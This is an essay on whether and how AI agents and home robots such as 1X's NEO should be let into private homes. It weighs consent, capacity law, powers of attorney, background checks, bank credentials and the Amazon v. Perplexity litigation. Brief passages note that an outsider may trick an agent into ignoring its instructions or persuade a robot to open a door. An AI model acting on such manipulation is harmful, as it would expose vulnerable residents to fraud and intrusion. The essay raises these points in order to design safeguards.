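# What would justify letting AI agents act inside private homes

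## Who is let into a home, and what AI agents can now do there

Home care is help with daily life in the place where a person lives, such as washing, dressing, cooking, shopping, paying bills or minding a small child. Relatives do much of it, and paid aides, nurses, cleaners and childminders do much of the rest. Most of these workers arrive as strangers. Societies rely on a few safeguards, which are arrangements that give a resident or society reason to let someone in. The resident agrees to the visit, someone checks the worker's background, an authority licenses the work, an agency takes responsibility for harm, and relatives or inspectors watch for signs of abuse.

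Companies now want to send AI agents into homes. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, through software or a robot body, with little step-by-step instruction. Some answer email and pay for shopping, and a few can carry a glass of water across a kitchen. Whether a household should admit one depends largely on whether the existing safeguards for people have a counterpart, meaning an arrangement for AI agents that does the same job in whatever form. For example, an AI agent has no criminal record to check, but another arrangement might serve the same purpose.

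### Why a home is a special case

Anyone who enters a home can see things the resident keeps from nearly everyone else, such as medicines, bank letters and the state of the bed. Lawmakers have long given the home specific protection. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches, and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires respect for a person's home and correspondence. These provisions are aimed at governments rather than private visitors such as cleaners. They are still relevant here because they cover homes and private papers together, and an AI agent may have access to either.

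A home also has few witnesses. When an aide shouts at a client in her bedroom, only the client hears it, whereas other customers would hear a shop assistant shout at a customer. If money goes missing from a drawer, perhaps only the aide and the client know what happened, and the client may not remember.

Someone who depends on an aide to get out of bed will also find it hard to complain about that aide, because she may lose tomorrow's visit if she does. Ordinary customers can protect themselves by leaving, but frail, disabled and very young people often can't, and they are the people who most need someone to come into the home.

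Suppose a woman of 84 with early dementia lives alone. Her daughter holds a power of attorney, a legal document that lets her make certain decisions in her mother's name. A human aide visits to help with washing and meals. The family has now been offered an AI assistant that would read and pay the bills, and a robot that would fetch things around the house and might later help the woman stand up from her chair.

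### Physical access and account-level access

An AI agent has physical access to a home when it can move, touch, open or carry things there, through a robot or connected devices. It can then bring a blanket or pick a shoe up off the stairs, but it can also knock over a kettle, stand in a doorway at the wrong moment or hand over the wrong pills. Because a robot has to see to move, physical access normally involves cameras too.

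A household robot can also let other people in. When 1X launched its household humanoid NEO, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) listed opening doors for guests among the things the robot would do from its first day. This is a modest convenience for a busy professional, but if the robot's owner is a woman with dementia, a caller who persuades it to open the door can get in without talking to her.

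The bill-paying assistant would have account-level access, meaning it could act in a resident's email, bank, shopping, health or smart-home accounts. An agent with this access can pay the gas company, reorder incontinence pads and move a doctor's appointment, but it can also pay a fraudster or cancel the insurance. Email needs particular care because many other services send password resets there, so an agent that controls the inbox can often reach accounts that nobody meant to open to it. An aide who would notice a broken cup on the floor could miss a wrong payment, because it shows up on a statement that may go unread.

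The two kinds of access overlap in a smart home. An agent with the login for an electronic lock can open the front door without having a body. A single product may also combine both kinds of access, which human households often avoid. In the woman's case, the aide has the door key and the daughter has the bank login, so neither could easily rob her and hide it. A robot with a built-in language model and a link to her accounts would have both kinds of access.

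### Home robots at the end of 2026

NEO is the best-known attempt to sell a general-purpose robot to households. It is about 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg, and Oitzman (2025) reports in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* that it can lift 70 kg and carry 25 kg. Its soft body and motors that pull on tendons are meant to keep its movements gentle. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. According to the launch announcement, NEO would open doors, fetch items and turn off the lights at night from the start, and learn more with each software update.

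When 1X's home robot, NEO, doesn't know a chore, its owner can book a remote operator, a person who sees through the robot's sensors and steers it from elsewhere. The Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes a day that Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent with NEO. The robot put forks in the dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from the fridge, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it for all of these tasks. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that operators will do a significant part of the early work. He has also said that the first buyers must accept an employee seeing them and their home through the cameras, though the company lets them control when and where this happens. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (2026) also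 predicts that remote operators will partly control the first robots.

So for now, a family that lets in such a robot also lets in the people who operate it. An operator, who may be in another city, could see the woman with dementia and move her belongings. Society can fairly ask of that operator everything it asks of a human aide.

Sources conflict on whether anyone outside 1X has received a NEO, mostly because promises, bookings and deliveries get mixed up. At launch, 1X sold early access with "priority delivery in 2026", and heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* repeated that schedule. In *NEO Factory* (2026), a statement of 30 April, 1X reported 10,000 robots booked within five days. A booking took a $200 deposit, so that figure measures interest better than sales. In the same statement, 1X told customers that some would get their robots in 2026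 and "some will get them later". It also said that the robots then leaving the factory were going first to its own staff for testing at home.

As of early December, no report seems to have appeared of NEO, 1X's humanoid robot, in a paying household. 1X has given no delivery count, but the number is probably zero or very few. A Компьютерра article of 25 October, whose headline translates as "Humanoids have finally come to flats, with one awkward nuance", describes a price, an order page and press demonstrations, but no customer with a robot. Nine days later, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and mentioned the chief executive's promise to put it in homes this year. Shipping a batch in the last weeks of December would keep that promise but add little to what anyone knows about how the robot behaves in strangers' homes.

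Rivals are at a similar stage or aim lower. *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (Popa, 2026) describes a $7,999 wheeled robot with two claws instead of fingers that folds laundry, makes beds and picks up toys. It works mostly by itself, but here too a remote operator can take over. The New York startup Tuesday Labs is taking deposits for a two-legged home robot that will ship no earlier than 2028, and according to *Media Monitor* (2026) the design still needs a major rework. Humanoids are already used in large numbers outside homes. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research count of more than 38,000 shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, with theme parks, shops and public venues accounting for most of the recent growth.

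Developers have reasons for starting outside the home. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (苏, 2026) reports that at a trade fair in Wuzhen in November, the crowd was enough to spoil a robot dog's demonstration of finding lost objects, and two Chinese developers said they would first build up experience in places such as hotels. Homes differ from one another far more than hotel rooms do. The US company Figure says its robots completed a little over half of their chores in homes they had never seen, which is a real advance but still far from what an aide can do. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* also reports an industry view that fetching, simple tidying, keeping watch and non-medical help for older people will reach ordinary homes first, in three to five years. In *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026), Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, is quoted as saying that robots in daily life are five to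 ten years away.

In the same article's example, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Most mistakes in fetching things are minor, such as dropping a spoon, but a single mistake while helping an 84-year-old out of her chair could break her hip.

Roboticists class these as different machines. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "service robots", which deliver and carry, have little contact with the people they serve and pose minimal risk, from "assistive robots", which help with moving, washing and eating, and act directly on a person's body. The woman's robot would start as a service robot, and a software update might make it an assistive one without changing its soft exterior or its name. Lifting strength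 alone wouldn't make that safe, because a 30 kg machine weighs perhaps half as much as the person leaning on it, and she could pull it over on top of herself. 1X hopes to serve elderly and disabled people eventually, but eWeek notes that the company is still refining those uses.

### Assistants and agents without a body

Account-level access doesn't require a robot body, and products that use it are already in ordinary use. In October 2024 Anthropic released an agent that works a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, and OpenAI released one in January 2025. During 2025 OpenAI added links to a user's email and calendar, and let some American users buy goods within a chat. Amazon began rolling out Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant built on large language models. Alexa+ can run the devices in a connected home, book services and order groceries.

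Robot makers, who started with hardware, are also moving into digital chores. In its launch announcement for NEO, 1X said the robot could schedule appointments and keep grocery lists. Koetsier describes a video in which a NEO head, rejected as a factory defect and set on a shelf, picks a film when asked, turns on the television and navigates the menus. Some 1X employees have connected such heads to their whole houses. Koetsier suggests the head may turn out to be as useful as the arms, which seems right for most chores that involve a screen.

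For the family, this makes the bill-paying assistant more alarming than the robot, even though the robot looks stranger and is what people picture when they worry about machines in the home. The robot's abilities are still mostly promised, and it relies on a human operator. Something close to the assistant could start this week with the daughter's permission, using software already on her phone, and she might not think of it as letting anyone into the home.

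### The five safeguards

Human carers come in under five safeguards, and each has its own job.

| Safeguard | Its job | For the woman's aide |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Gives authority to enter or act | The woman, or her daughter on her behalf, agrees to the visits |
| Background check | Sorts people by past conduct | The agency searches records under the aide's verified name |
| Licence | Sets a minimum of competence | An authority approves the agency or the aide, and can withdraw approval |
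| Liability | Gives someone a reason to take care | The agency pays if the aide injures her |
| Detection | Catches what the others miss | The daughter notices a bruise or an odd withdrawal |

None of these safeguards is enough alone. Permission gives the aide a right to be in the house but doesn't show that the aide is honest, and a clean record doesn't show that the aide can lift someone safely. Detection matters more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests, because other safeguards depend on it. An agency has little to fear from liability for harms that nobody notices. A background check can only turn up conduct that somebody caught and recorded, so where detection is poor, people who have done harm can still have clean records.

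This also limits the evidence. Much of the best research on whether these safeguards work on human carers comes from nursing homes, where researchers can find many residents, workers and records in one building. Private homes have less oversight. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compare the two settings. Care homes usually have staff on site, scheduled rounds and a set route for raising an alarm, and they must satisfy accreditation and audit. Private homes have no formal staff on site, often long gaps between visits, and record-keeping that varies by household.

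The woman's aide works alone, while a nursing-home aide who handles a resident roughly may have a colleague close enough to notice. The share of abuse detected in nursing homes is therefore probably an upper limit on what would be detected in her home. It isn't obvious whether nursing-home figures would overstate or understate how often abuse happens in private homes. Fewer witnesses make abuse easier to hide, but people who can still live at home tend to be less frail, and their aides aren't rushing between a dozen beds.

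Trials of robots have the same weakness. In a care home, trained staff can get a stuck robot moving again. If the woman's robot falls across the hallway an hour after the aide has left, it may lie there until the next visit, and she will have to get past it.

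## Permission: who can give it and how far it reaches

Permission is the resident's own consent to entry or action, and it almost always has limits of place, purpose and time, even when nobody states them. An aide who may enter a resident's bathroom at nine to help her wash may not go through the desk during that visit or come back at midnight.

In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court said that permission to enter someone's property is limited to a particular area and "a specific purpose". Police officers without a warrant had led a drug-sniffing dog onto a suspect's porch, and the state argued that this was allowed because anyone may walk up to a front door. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, agreed that custom gives every caller unspoken permission to take the front path, knock, wait briefly and then leave unless invited to stay. But he concluded that searching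 the porch with a trained dog went beyond that permission.

Four of the nine justices dissented. According to the Federalist Society's summary, they argued that trespass law had never limited the permission to callers with a particular purpose, so it covered police gathering evidence as well. The decision binds police, not robot makers, but the disagreement matters for household robots because a robot crossing the living room to fetch a blanket takes the same path as one filming the room for its maker. An onlooker can check where and when the robot moves, but not why. Any limit on an AI agent's purpose therefore has to be turned into a limit on something people can check, such as what footage leaves the house and what the company may use it for.

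Scalia calls this permission a "license", in an old legal sense that has little to do with an electrician's official licence, which is evidence of competence. The electrician still has to ask to come in. Permission is also separate from trust. A resident may trust a neighbour of thirty years but not want him in her bedroom, and she may let in a meter reader she doesn't trust and follow him from room to room.

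People can also trust a machine without knowing what they have allowed. For *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) interviewed five older adults who were becoming experienced users of voice assistants, using cards made from each person's earlier interviews and device logs. The participants expressed little worry at first. As they worked through the cards, they showed that they didn't know who could access their data and had trouble telling the assistant's built-in functions from other companies' apps. That confusion is understandable, because an assistant speaks in one voice even though thousands of outside developers may supply its apps.

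Cuadra and colleagues concluded that their five participants understood too little to give proper consent, though a sample that small can't show how common the problem is. The researchers also cite a comparison in which people aged 65 and over reported fewer privacy concerns about voice assistants than younger adults did, and they ask whether the older group fully understood the risks. If it didn't, a resident's lack of concern is poor evidence of consent.

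### Who consents when capacity is fading

Dementia gradually reduces a person's ability to make decisions. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that an adult has capacity and requires it to be assessed separately for each decision. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate a choice by any means. An unwise choice doesn't prove incapacity. Whoever is helping must first try to make the decision easier, for example by asking in the morning if the person is clearer then, or by showing them the robot instead of describing it. American states word their tests differently but also generally assess capacity for the particular decision.

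The woman may well be able to decide whether a robot can bring her water, because she can see the machine and the glass and can say no. It is harder for her to decide whether the maker may keep video of her kitchen and train future robots on it, because she has to understand that the footage will be kept after the errand is over and that strangers may watch it. A single signature at installation would cover both decisions, even though she might have the capacity to make only the first.

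She may also forget what she agreed to. Aides routinely handle this by explaining at the door who they are and why they have come, and by noticing if the woman looks frightened. A robot could say what it is and why it has come, in the same few words each time, and leave if she objects. That wouldn't satisfy a legal test of capacity, but it would give her a chance to refuse, which matters because permission she gave months earlier means little if she no longer knows what the robot is.

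Once the mother can no longer make a decision, her daughter may be able to make it under the power of attorney. How far the daughter's authority reaches depends on the document. In England and Wales, one kind of lasting power of attorney covers property and money, and another covers health and welfare, including daily care. The daughter can use the financial power while her mother still has capacity, if her mother agrees. She can use the welfare power only for decisions her mother can't make. American states also usually treat medical decisions separately.

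The family's two products may therefore need two different authorities. Paying bills is a financial matter, but using a robot to help the woman out of her chair is part of her care. A daughter with only the financial power could buy the robot and still have no authority to let it handle her mother.

Even within the scope of a power of attorney, the daughter must act in her mother's interests. The English Act lets her make only modest gifts from her mother's money, on occasions such as birthdays. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that more than half of American states have adopted, requires her to follow her mother's reasonable expectations where she knows them. By default, it also requires her to keep records of what she receives and spends.

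The same model law forbids the daughter to delegate her authority unless the document expressly allows it, and it isn't clear whether setting up a bill-paying agent counts as delegation. An agent that pays a fixed list of bills is close to a standing order, which nobody would call delegation, but one that decides which of two overdue bills to pay first is using judgement that the mother entrusted to her daughter. A family that wants an agent to make such decisions should ask a lawyer to write that permission into the document while the mother can still sign.

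### When the daughter says yes and the mother says no

While the woman has capacity to make a decision, the decision is hers. Her daughter can act for her under the power of attorney but can't use it to overrule her. Once she loses that capacity, the daughter decides, but the English Act still requires her to consider her mother's past and present wishes and feelings. If the mother always hated being filmed, that counts against the cameras even when she can no longer explain why.

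Most conflicts will be small and sudden. Suppose the daughter has scheduled the robot to bring tablets at ten, and her mother tells it to get out. The robot can't reliably judge the mother's capacity at that moment, and the daughter is forty miles away. The best rule is probably to make refusing easier than permitting. Anyone in the room could stop the robot, but only the mother, or the daughter acting within her powers, could extend what it may do. The robot would leave and tell the daughter that her mother hadn't taken the tablets. Some refusals will harm the mother, and a person then has to decide what to do. A good aide also stops when refused, because washing someone who is fighting it is a form of restraint, which the law allows only narrowly.

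Money is harder, because both obeying and refusing can do damage. The mother might tell the bill-paying assistant to send $500 to her grandson. She may be acting out of generosity, or a swindler may have phoned her pretending to be the grandson. The daughter might block the payment to protect her mother, or because she expects to inherit whatever her mother doesn't spend. An agent that obeys whoever set it up will always side with the daughter. It would do better to hold the payment and tell both women. If they still disagree, the bank or, as a last resort, a court can review the payment.

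Consumer products tend to favour the person who opened the account, who may not live in the house. By default, Amazon saves what people say to Alexa, along with background noise and conversations the device picks up by accident. Cuadra and colleagues point out that anyone with the account password, such as a child, grandchild or technical helper, can access these recordings. A daughter who installs the speaker as a kindness can then listen to recordings of her mother at home, even though her mother may never have agreed to that.

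### Visitors, children and the aide

A robot's cameras also capture people whom nobody asked for permission, such as the aide who works there for hours, grandchildren playing on the floor, or a plumber who comes for ten minutes. The woman can agree to the robot for herself but not for these other people.

The law unevenly protects people whom a home robot records. US federal law generally lets someone record a conversation if one party to it consents, while California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. If a robot records an aide phoning her sister from the kitchen, it may do so without the consent of either person on the call. European data protection law exempts purely household activities, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that uses household footage to improve its products.

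Making every visitor sign a form would be unreasonable. A clear notice at the door is probably enough for a plumber, provided the robot keeps nothing. The robot has to sense people to avoid walking into them, but it can do that with images it discards within seconds. Storing the footage, or sending it to a remote operator or a training set, should require the consent of the people in it. For a small grandchild, a parent should give that consent, and the parent may be neither the resident nor the account holder.

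The aide's agreement needs the most protection, because she may lose a client by refusing. Her agency could tell her about the robot before offering her the shift and let her switch the cameras off during breaks. It could also give her access to any footage used against her. Recordings can help catch abuse, which may justify keeping some of them, but not without her knowledge.

Older children have their own views about what information an agent should have. In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) worked with 13 pairs of American parents and children aged 13 to 15. They interviewed each person alone for 20 minutes, and a week later brought each pair back for two hours to imagine agents for their home. The families wanted separate agents for separate jobs, including a household manager, a tutor and a family therapist. They also wanted limits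 on what information each agent could have, even if one system ran them all, and the children wanted a say in what information reached their parents.

These families were imagining products rather than living with them, and 12 of the 13 parents had at least a bachelor's degree. A woman of 84 may not share their wishes, though she too may tell her aide things she wouldn't tell her daughter. Wen and colleagues propose keeping each agent's memory separate and asking for consent in conversation. In the woman's home, separate memories would keep what the robot overhears in the bedroom from the bill-paying assistant, even if the same company sold both. The researchers' own consent procedure is also worth copying. They told the children they could decline to take part even if their parents had agreed.

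### What 1X's controls cover

1X has turned some of these limits into settings for NEO. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, owners use an app to set the hours when a remote operator may take control and to mark no-go zones such as bedrooms and bathrooms. 1X also promises to blur the face of anyone who doesn't wish to appear. The Jerusalem Post adds that owners can specify the operator's tasks and must approve before an operator takes control. This is a serious attempt to limit access by place, purpose and time. The no-go zones also give families one protection they lack with a human aide, who can walk into any unlocked room.

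But the owner gives the approval. If the daughter bought the robot, she could approve a session from her office while her mother is in her nightdress. Ynetnews describes the no-go zones as applying under remote control, so it is unclear where the robot may go and record when it works by itself. The zones also keep the robot out of rooms where a frail person most needs help, such as the bathroom, and a family that wants help there would have to give up the protection.

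Blurring has similar gaps. It hides a face but not a voice, a pill bottle or a bank letter, and an operator who knows that one old woman lives in the house doesn't need to see her face to identify her. A visitor can ask for blurring only if someone has told them that an operator can see them. The household also doesn't learn who the operator is by approving a session, which is a matter for background checks.

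TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's assurance that it uses data from real tasks to improve NEO, doesn't sell it or build profiles from it, and lets customers opt out. An opt-out treats silence as permission, which is a poor default for someone with dementia. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X's Børnich presents privacy as a sliding scale on which a household that gives up more data gets a more capable robot. He has a point, since robots do learn from footage of homes, but this puts pressure on the people who need the most help to share their data.

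### Permission to act in an account

Families commonly share passwords to give one another access to accounts, but this is the worst way to give access to an AI agent. With the mother's banking password, the agent could do almost anything she could do online, possibly including changing the password. The bank couldn't tell the agent from her, so it couldn't limit what the agent did without limiting her too. It might also refuse to refund a loss because she had shared her password. To end the agent's access, the family would have to change the password for everybody who uses it.

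Some products keep the password away from the agent. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its new assistant, Muse, puts login details in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. If this works as Meta describes, the agent can't leak the password, but once it has logged in, it can still do whatever the password allows.

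A bank mandate limits access more carefully. The account holder tells the bank that a named person may operate the account, and that person usually gets a separate login, which the bank can cancel without affecting anyone else's access. But a mandate often covers the whole account, and banks designed it for people rather than AI agents. In Britain it also lapses when the account holder loses mental capacity, and the family then needs a power of attorney.

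A delegated credential, which is a digital pass that a service issues to a program for a limited purpose, suits software better. The daughter logs in at the bank herself and sees the permissions the assistant has requested. If she approves, the bank gives the assistant a code that is separate from the password. The assistant sends this code with every request, and the bank refuses any request that falls outside the permitted task or amount or comes after the expiry date. Many apps already connect to people's calendars in roughly this way, through a standard called OAuth. British banks use similar approvals, with caps on each payment and on the total for each period, to let customers move money automatically between their own accounts.

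The advantage is that the bank itself refuses any payment over the limit. If the daughter only typed "never pay more than $300" into the assistant's settings, the limit would hold only as long as the assistant followed it. An agent can misread an instruction, and an outsider may trick it into ignoring one.

For the woman's bills, a permission might look like this:

| Term | What the family agrees | Who enforces it |
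|---|---|---|
| Given by | The mother, with her daughter present, or the daughter under the power of attorney if her mother can't decide | The bank, which holds a copy of the document |
| Task | Pay the gas, electricity, water, phone and pharmacy bills | The bank, through a fixed list of payees |
| Amount | At most $300 a bill and $900 a month | The bank |
| Reading | Only bills sent to a separate email address | The email provider |
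| Ask first | Any bill a third higher than in the same month last year | The assistant |
| Never | Add a payee, change a password, borrow, invest or make gifts | The bank, by leaving these powers out of the credential |
| Reporting | A monthly list of payments, on paper for the mother and by email for the daughter | The daughter, who compares it with the bank statement |
| Ends | After 90 days, or at once if either woman tells the bank | The bank |

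The separate email address keeps the assistant out of the main inbox, where password resets arrive. The rule about unusually high bills is the weakest term because it depends on the assistant. If it fails, the caps still limit the loss to $300 on one bill and $900 in the month, and the money goes to a company the family already deals with. The 90-day expiry gives the family of someone with dementia a regular occasion to ask whether she still understands and wants the arrangement, though it would be a nuisance for most customers.

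### When the platform refuses the agent

An agent can use a delegated credential only if the service supports it. If a shop doesn't, the agent can still use the ordinary website under the customer's login, but the shop may object. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American case on whether the customer's consent is enough when the shop objects.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had agreed to keep AI agents out of the Amazon store until the companies reached terms, but was now deploying agents that logged into customers' accounts without telling Amazon. Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of configuring Comet to hide the agent's activity and arguing that trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" was still unlawful (Insurance Journal,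 2025). Perplexity called this bullying and a threat to users' choice.

In March 2026 a trial judge provisionally barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and concluded that this probably broke federal and Californian anti-hacking law. At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung offered one analogy, that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", and said much of the case depended on which analogy was right, according to Stockopedia.

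The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) explained that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The federal law punishes a person who enters a computer without authorisation, and Smith called the assistant "a tool, not a person". On these facts, he concluded that the user was the one entering Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

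The ruling does not give people a right to send an agent anywhere they like. Judge Smith left open whether a company with more control over its agent would itself be entering, and whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. In 2016 the same court held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to generate messages on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though its users had consented. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's commentary, advises makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their tools visit. A bill-paying assistant that logged into accounts from its maker's servers would make that kind of connection. The court confined its "tool" remark to the anti-hacking law, so the remark doesn't prove that a daughter who uses an agent hasn't delegated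 her powers.

In a footnote, Judge Smith added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon first asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Users saw a notice that the agent violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, also based on contract, Constantin reports. That is the latest reported step, and the case is back with the trial court.

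For now, a customer's consent probably protects the maker of an agent like Comet from an anti-hacking claim in the western states. That consent doesn't oblige a platform to serve the agent, and the customer may be breaking her contract with the platform by sending it. If the woman's assistant orders her incontinence pads from Amazon and Amazon blocks the assistant overnight, the pads won't come, and she may not notice until she has run out. Her daughter needs to know when an order fails and needs another way to place it.

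Amazon's demand that other companies' agents identify themselves is reasonable, even though Amazon has an interest here because it has AI agents of its own. A bank can hold an agent to a $300 limit only if the bank knows that an agent is making the request. But a platform could use this information to shut out competitors, so requiring agents to identify themselves would work best if platforms also had to give a good reason, such as security, for turning one away.

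## Background checks: what a past record can show

A family may know nothing about the past of an aide it lets in, so her agency runs a background check, which is a search of records about a person's past conduct, tied to a verified identity. A conviction only weakly predicts whether a human aide will commit abuse, but the agency can at least be confident that the aide at the door is the person in the records. Nobody can assume that an AI agent is still the one its records describe, because a company can change nearly everything about it overnight and keep the name.

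### How a check works

The check on the woman's aide starts by establishing who she is. A name search can miss an aide who has changed her name or turn up a stranger with the same one, so the more thorough checks use fingerprints. Officials then search state and FBI criminal records, and a registry of care workers found to have abused, neglected or stolen from residents. The registry matters because a state can make such a finding without a criminal conviction. Neither the criminal records nor the registry will show abuse that nobody reported.

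Next, someone compares the results with a list of disqualifying offences. US federal law bars people with certain convictions from long-term care work, and states add others, so the lists run from murder to forgery. Surprisingly little evidence supports them. The Lewin Group's *Ensuring a Qualified Long-Term Care Workforce* (2006), a study for the US health department, found that states disagreed about which crimes to include and that their reasons were unclear.

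Between 2010 and 2024 the federal government helped states pay for better checks through the National Background Check Program. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) assessed the results in *National Background Check Program for Long-Term Care Providers* (2024). Twenty-five states had an appeals process, which let applicants correct a wrong record or argue that they should be allowed to work. Twenty-two let applicants start work provisionally, typically after the search by name, so an aide could meet clients before the fingerprint results, the most reliable part of the check, arrived.

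A background check covers the past only up to the day someone runs it. The FBI's Rap Back service covers what happens afterwards by keeping a worker's fingerprints and sending an alert if they match a new arrest or court record. One state told HHS OIG that a care facility learned only through such an alert that a trusted employee had been arrested off duty for exploiting the elderly.

Alerts can also get lost. Maryland's Office of Program Evaluation and Government Accountability counted 16 states using the federal service in its *Evaluation of Maryland's Use of Rap Back* (2026). When fingerprints match, the subscribing agency first gets an email asking whether it still employs or licenses the person. The FBI requires this step to protect privacy. If nobody replies, the full alert never goes out. In Maryland, about 24% of these emails went unanswered between 2022 and 2025. Some agencies wrongly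 believed they had subscribed, so they could take a lack of alerts to mean a clean record. The service also misses any offence for which nobody takes fingerprints. Its use is still spreading. In December 2025, the California Department of Justice opened it to every agency in the state that screens applicants (*New Federal Rap Back Service Available*, 2025).

### What the national programme achieved

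Twenty-nine states, counting Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia, took part in the National Background Check Program. They disqualified at least 106,000 people while participating and spent about $111 million in federal and state money on their systems. Seventeen of them reported disqualifying another 254,000 people after leaving the program.

HHS OIG concluded that the programme had prevented abuse. It inferred this from the number of people disqualified, states' decisions to keep their systems running, and officials' accounts of how well the checks worked, rather than from a count of abuse. We can't tell from the figures whether a disqualified applicant would have robbed a resident or been an excellent aide.

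The state figures are another reason for caution. Across the states that reported usable data, about 4% of 2.6 million checks ended in disqualification, and Florida alone turned away 64,717 people. Alaska disqualified 8% of applicants, while Delaware disqualified 0.1%. Most of that gap must come from different lists of offences and different ways of counting, since applicants in Alaska can't plausibly be eighty times as dangerous as those in Delaware.

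Gai, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of National Background Check Program on Nursing Home Deficiency*, came closer to measuring harm by using the citations that inspectors issue when a nursing home breaks federal standards. Their data covered 18 states that joined the programme and 24 that didn't, with 96,261 nursing-home-years (one home observed for one year) between 2009 and 2016. For each group of states that joined in the same year, they measured how citations changed afterwards and subtracted the change in states that never joined. This removes the influence of anything that affected the whole country equally, provided citations in both groups would have changed in the same way without the programme.

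The chance that a home received a citation for abuse, neglect or exploitation fell by 2.9 percentage points from about 27% at the start, a relative fall of roughly 11%. Gai and colleagues found no change in citations for environmental safety, which staff vetting shouldn't affect. That makes it less likely that inspectors in the programme states had simply become more lenient.

This is the best evidence that stronger checks protect residents, but the true effect may be smaller than 11%. One of the six citation codes that Gai and colleagues counted also covers homes that employ someone with a disqualifying record, and better checks would reduce those citations even if no resident became safer. The results also varied, and Ohio, Oregon and Kansas, which joined late, showed no clear fall in health citations overall. The researchers warn that citations depend on how each state inspects.

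The study by Gai and colleagues also does not compare checks with no checks. *An Assessment of State Employee Background Check Policies for Improving Quality* (Mehboob, Kaskie and Sharma, 2024) found that states with and without programme grants differed in which employers and offences they covered, but little in how they ran the checks. The benefit Gai and colleagues measured is therefore the benefit of stricter checks over looser ones. *Limiting Managerial Discretion by Regulation* (Roberts, Amirkhanyan and colleagues, 2022) linked the programme to fewer citations and higher quality ratings, and singled out the fingerprinting requirement, which suggests that confirming identity is one of the parts that matter.

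### How much a conviction predicts

Kansas has rare data on whether nurse aides with convictions go on to do more harm. Between December 1990 and March 2005, the state entered 710 people in its registry after finding that they had abused, neglected or exploited residents. The Lewin Group reports that 21% of them had an earlier non-disqualifying conviction, compared with 14% of all nurse aides in the state.

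To illustrate these percentages, suppose 100 of 10,000 aides are later found to have harmed someone. The 100 is invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but the split follows the Kansas figures.

| Earlier conviction | Aides | Later found to have done harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,400 | 21 | 1.5% |
| No | 8,600 | 79 | 0.9% |
| All aides | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

Aides with a conviction were about 1.6 times as likely to end up in the registry as aides without one, but 79% of those in the registry had no conviction. An agency that refused everyone with a record would avoid 21 aides with a later finding against them, but would also turn away 1,379 without one. If the woman's daughter learns that her mother's aide has a clean record, she should lower her estimate of the risk only from 1% to about 0.9%.

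The Kansas figures probably understate how much a serious record matters, because the state had already barred people with the worst convictions and the comparison includes only those who passed the check. The figures could also be biased in the other direction, since an investigator who knows that an aide has a conviction may be more willing to believe a complaint about her. The Lewin Group couldn't see the type or date of the convictions, so its comparison treats an old shoplifting case the same as a recent fraud.

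National data are similar. HHS OIG's *Criminal Convictions for Nurse Aides With Substantiated Findings of Abuse* checked the criminal records of every aide who had a finding recorded on a state registry in 2010. It found that 19% had an earlier conviction, most commonly for a property crime such as burglary or writing bad cheques. Aides found to have abused or neglected residents were 3.2 times as likely to have a conviction for a crime against a person as aides found to have stolen from residents.

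HHS OIG's *Nursing Facilities' Employment of Individuals With Criminal Convictions* found that 5% of nursing-facility employees had a conviction. That figure covers all employees, including nurses and managers, while the 19% covers only aides, so comparing the two would make a record look far more predictive than it did in Kansas.

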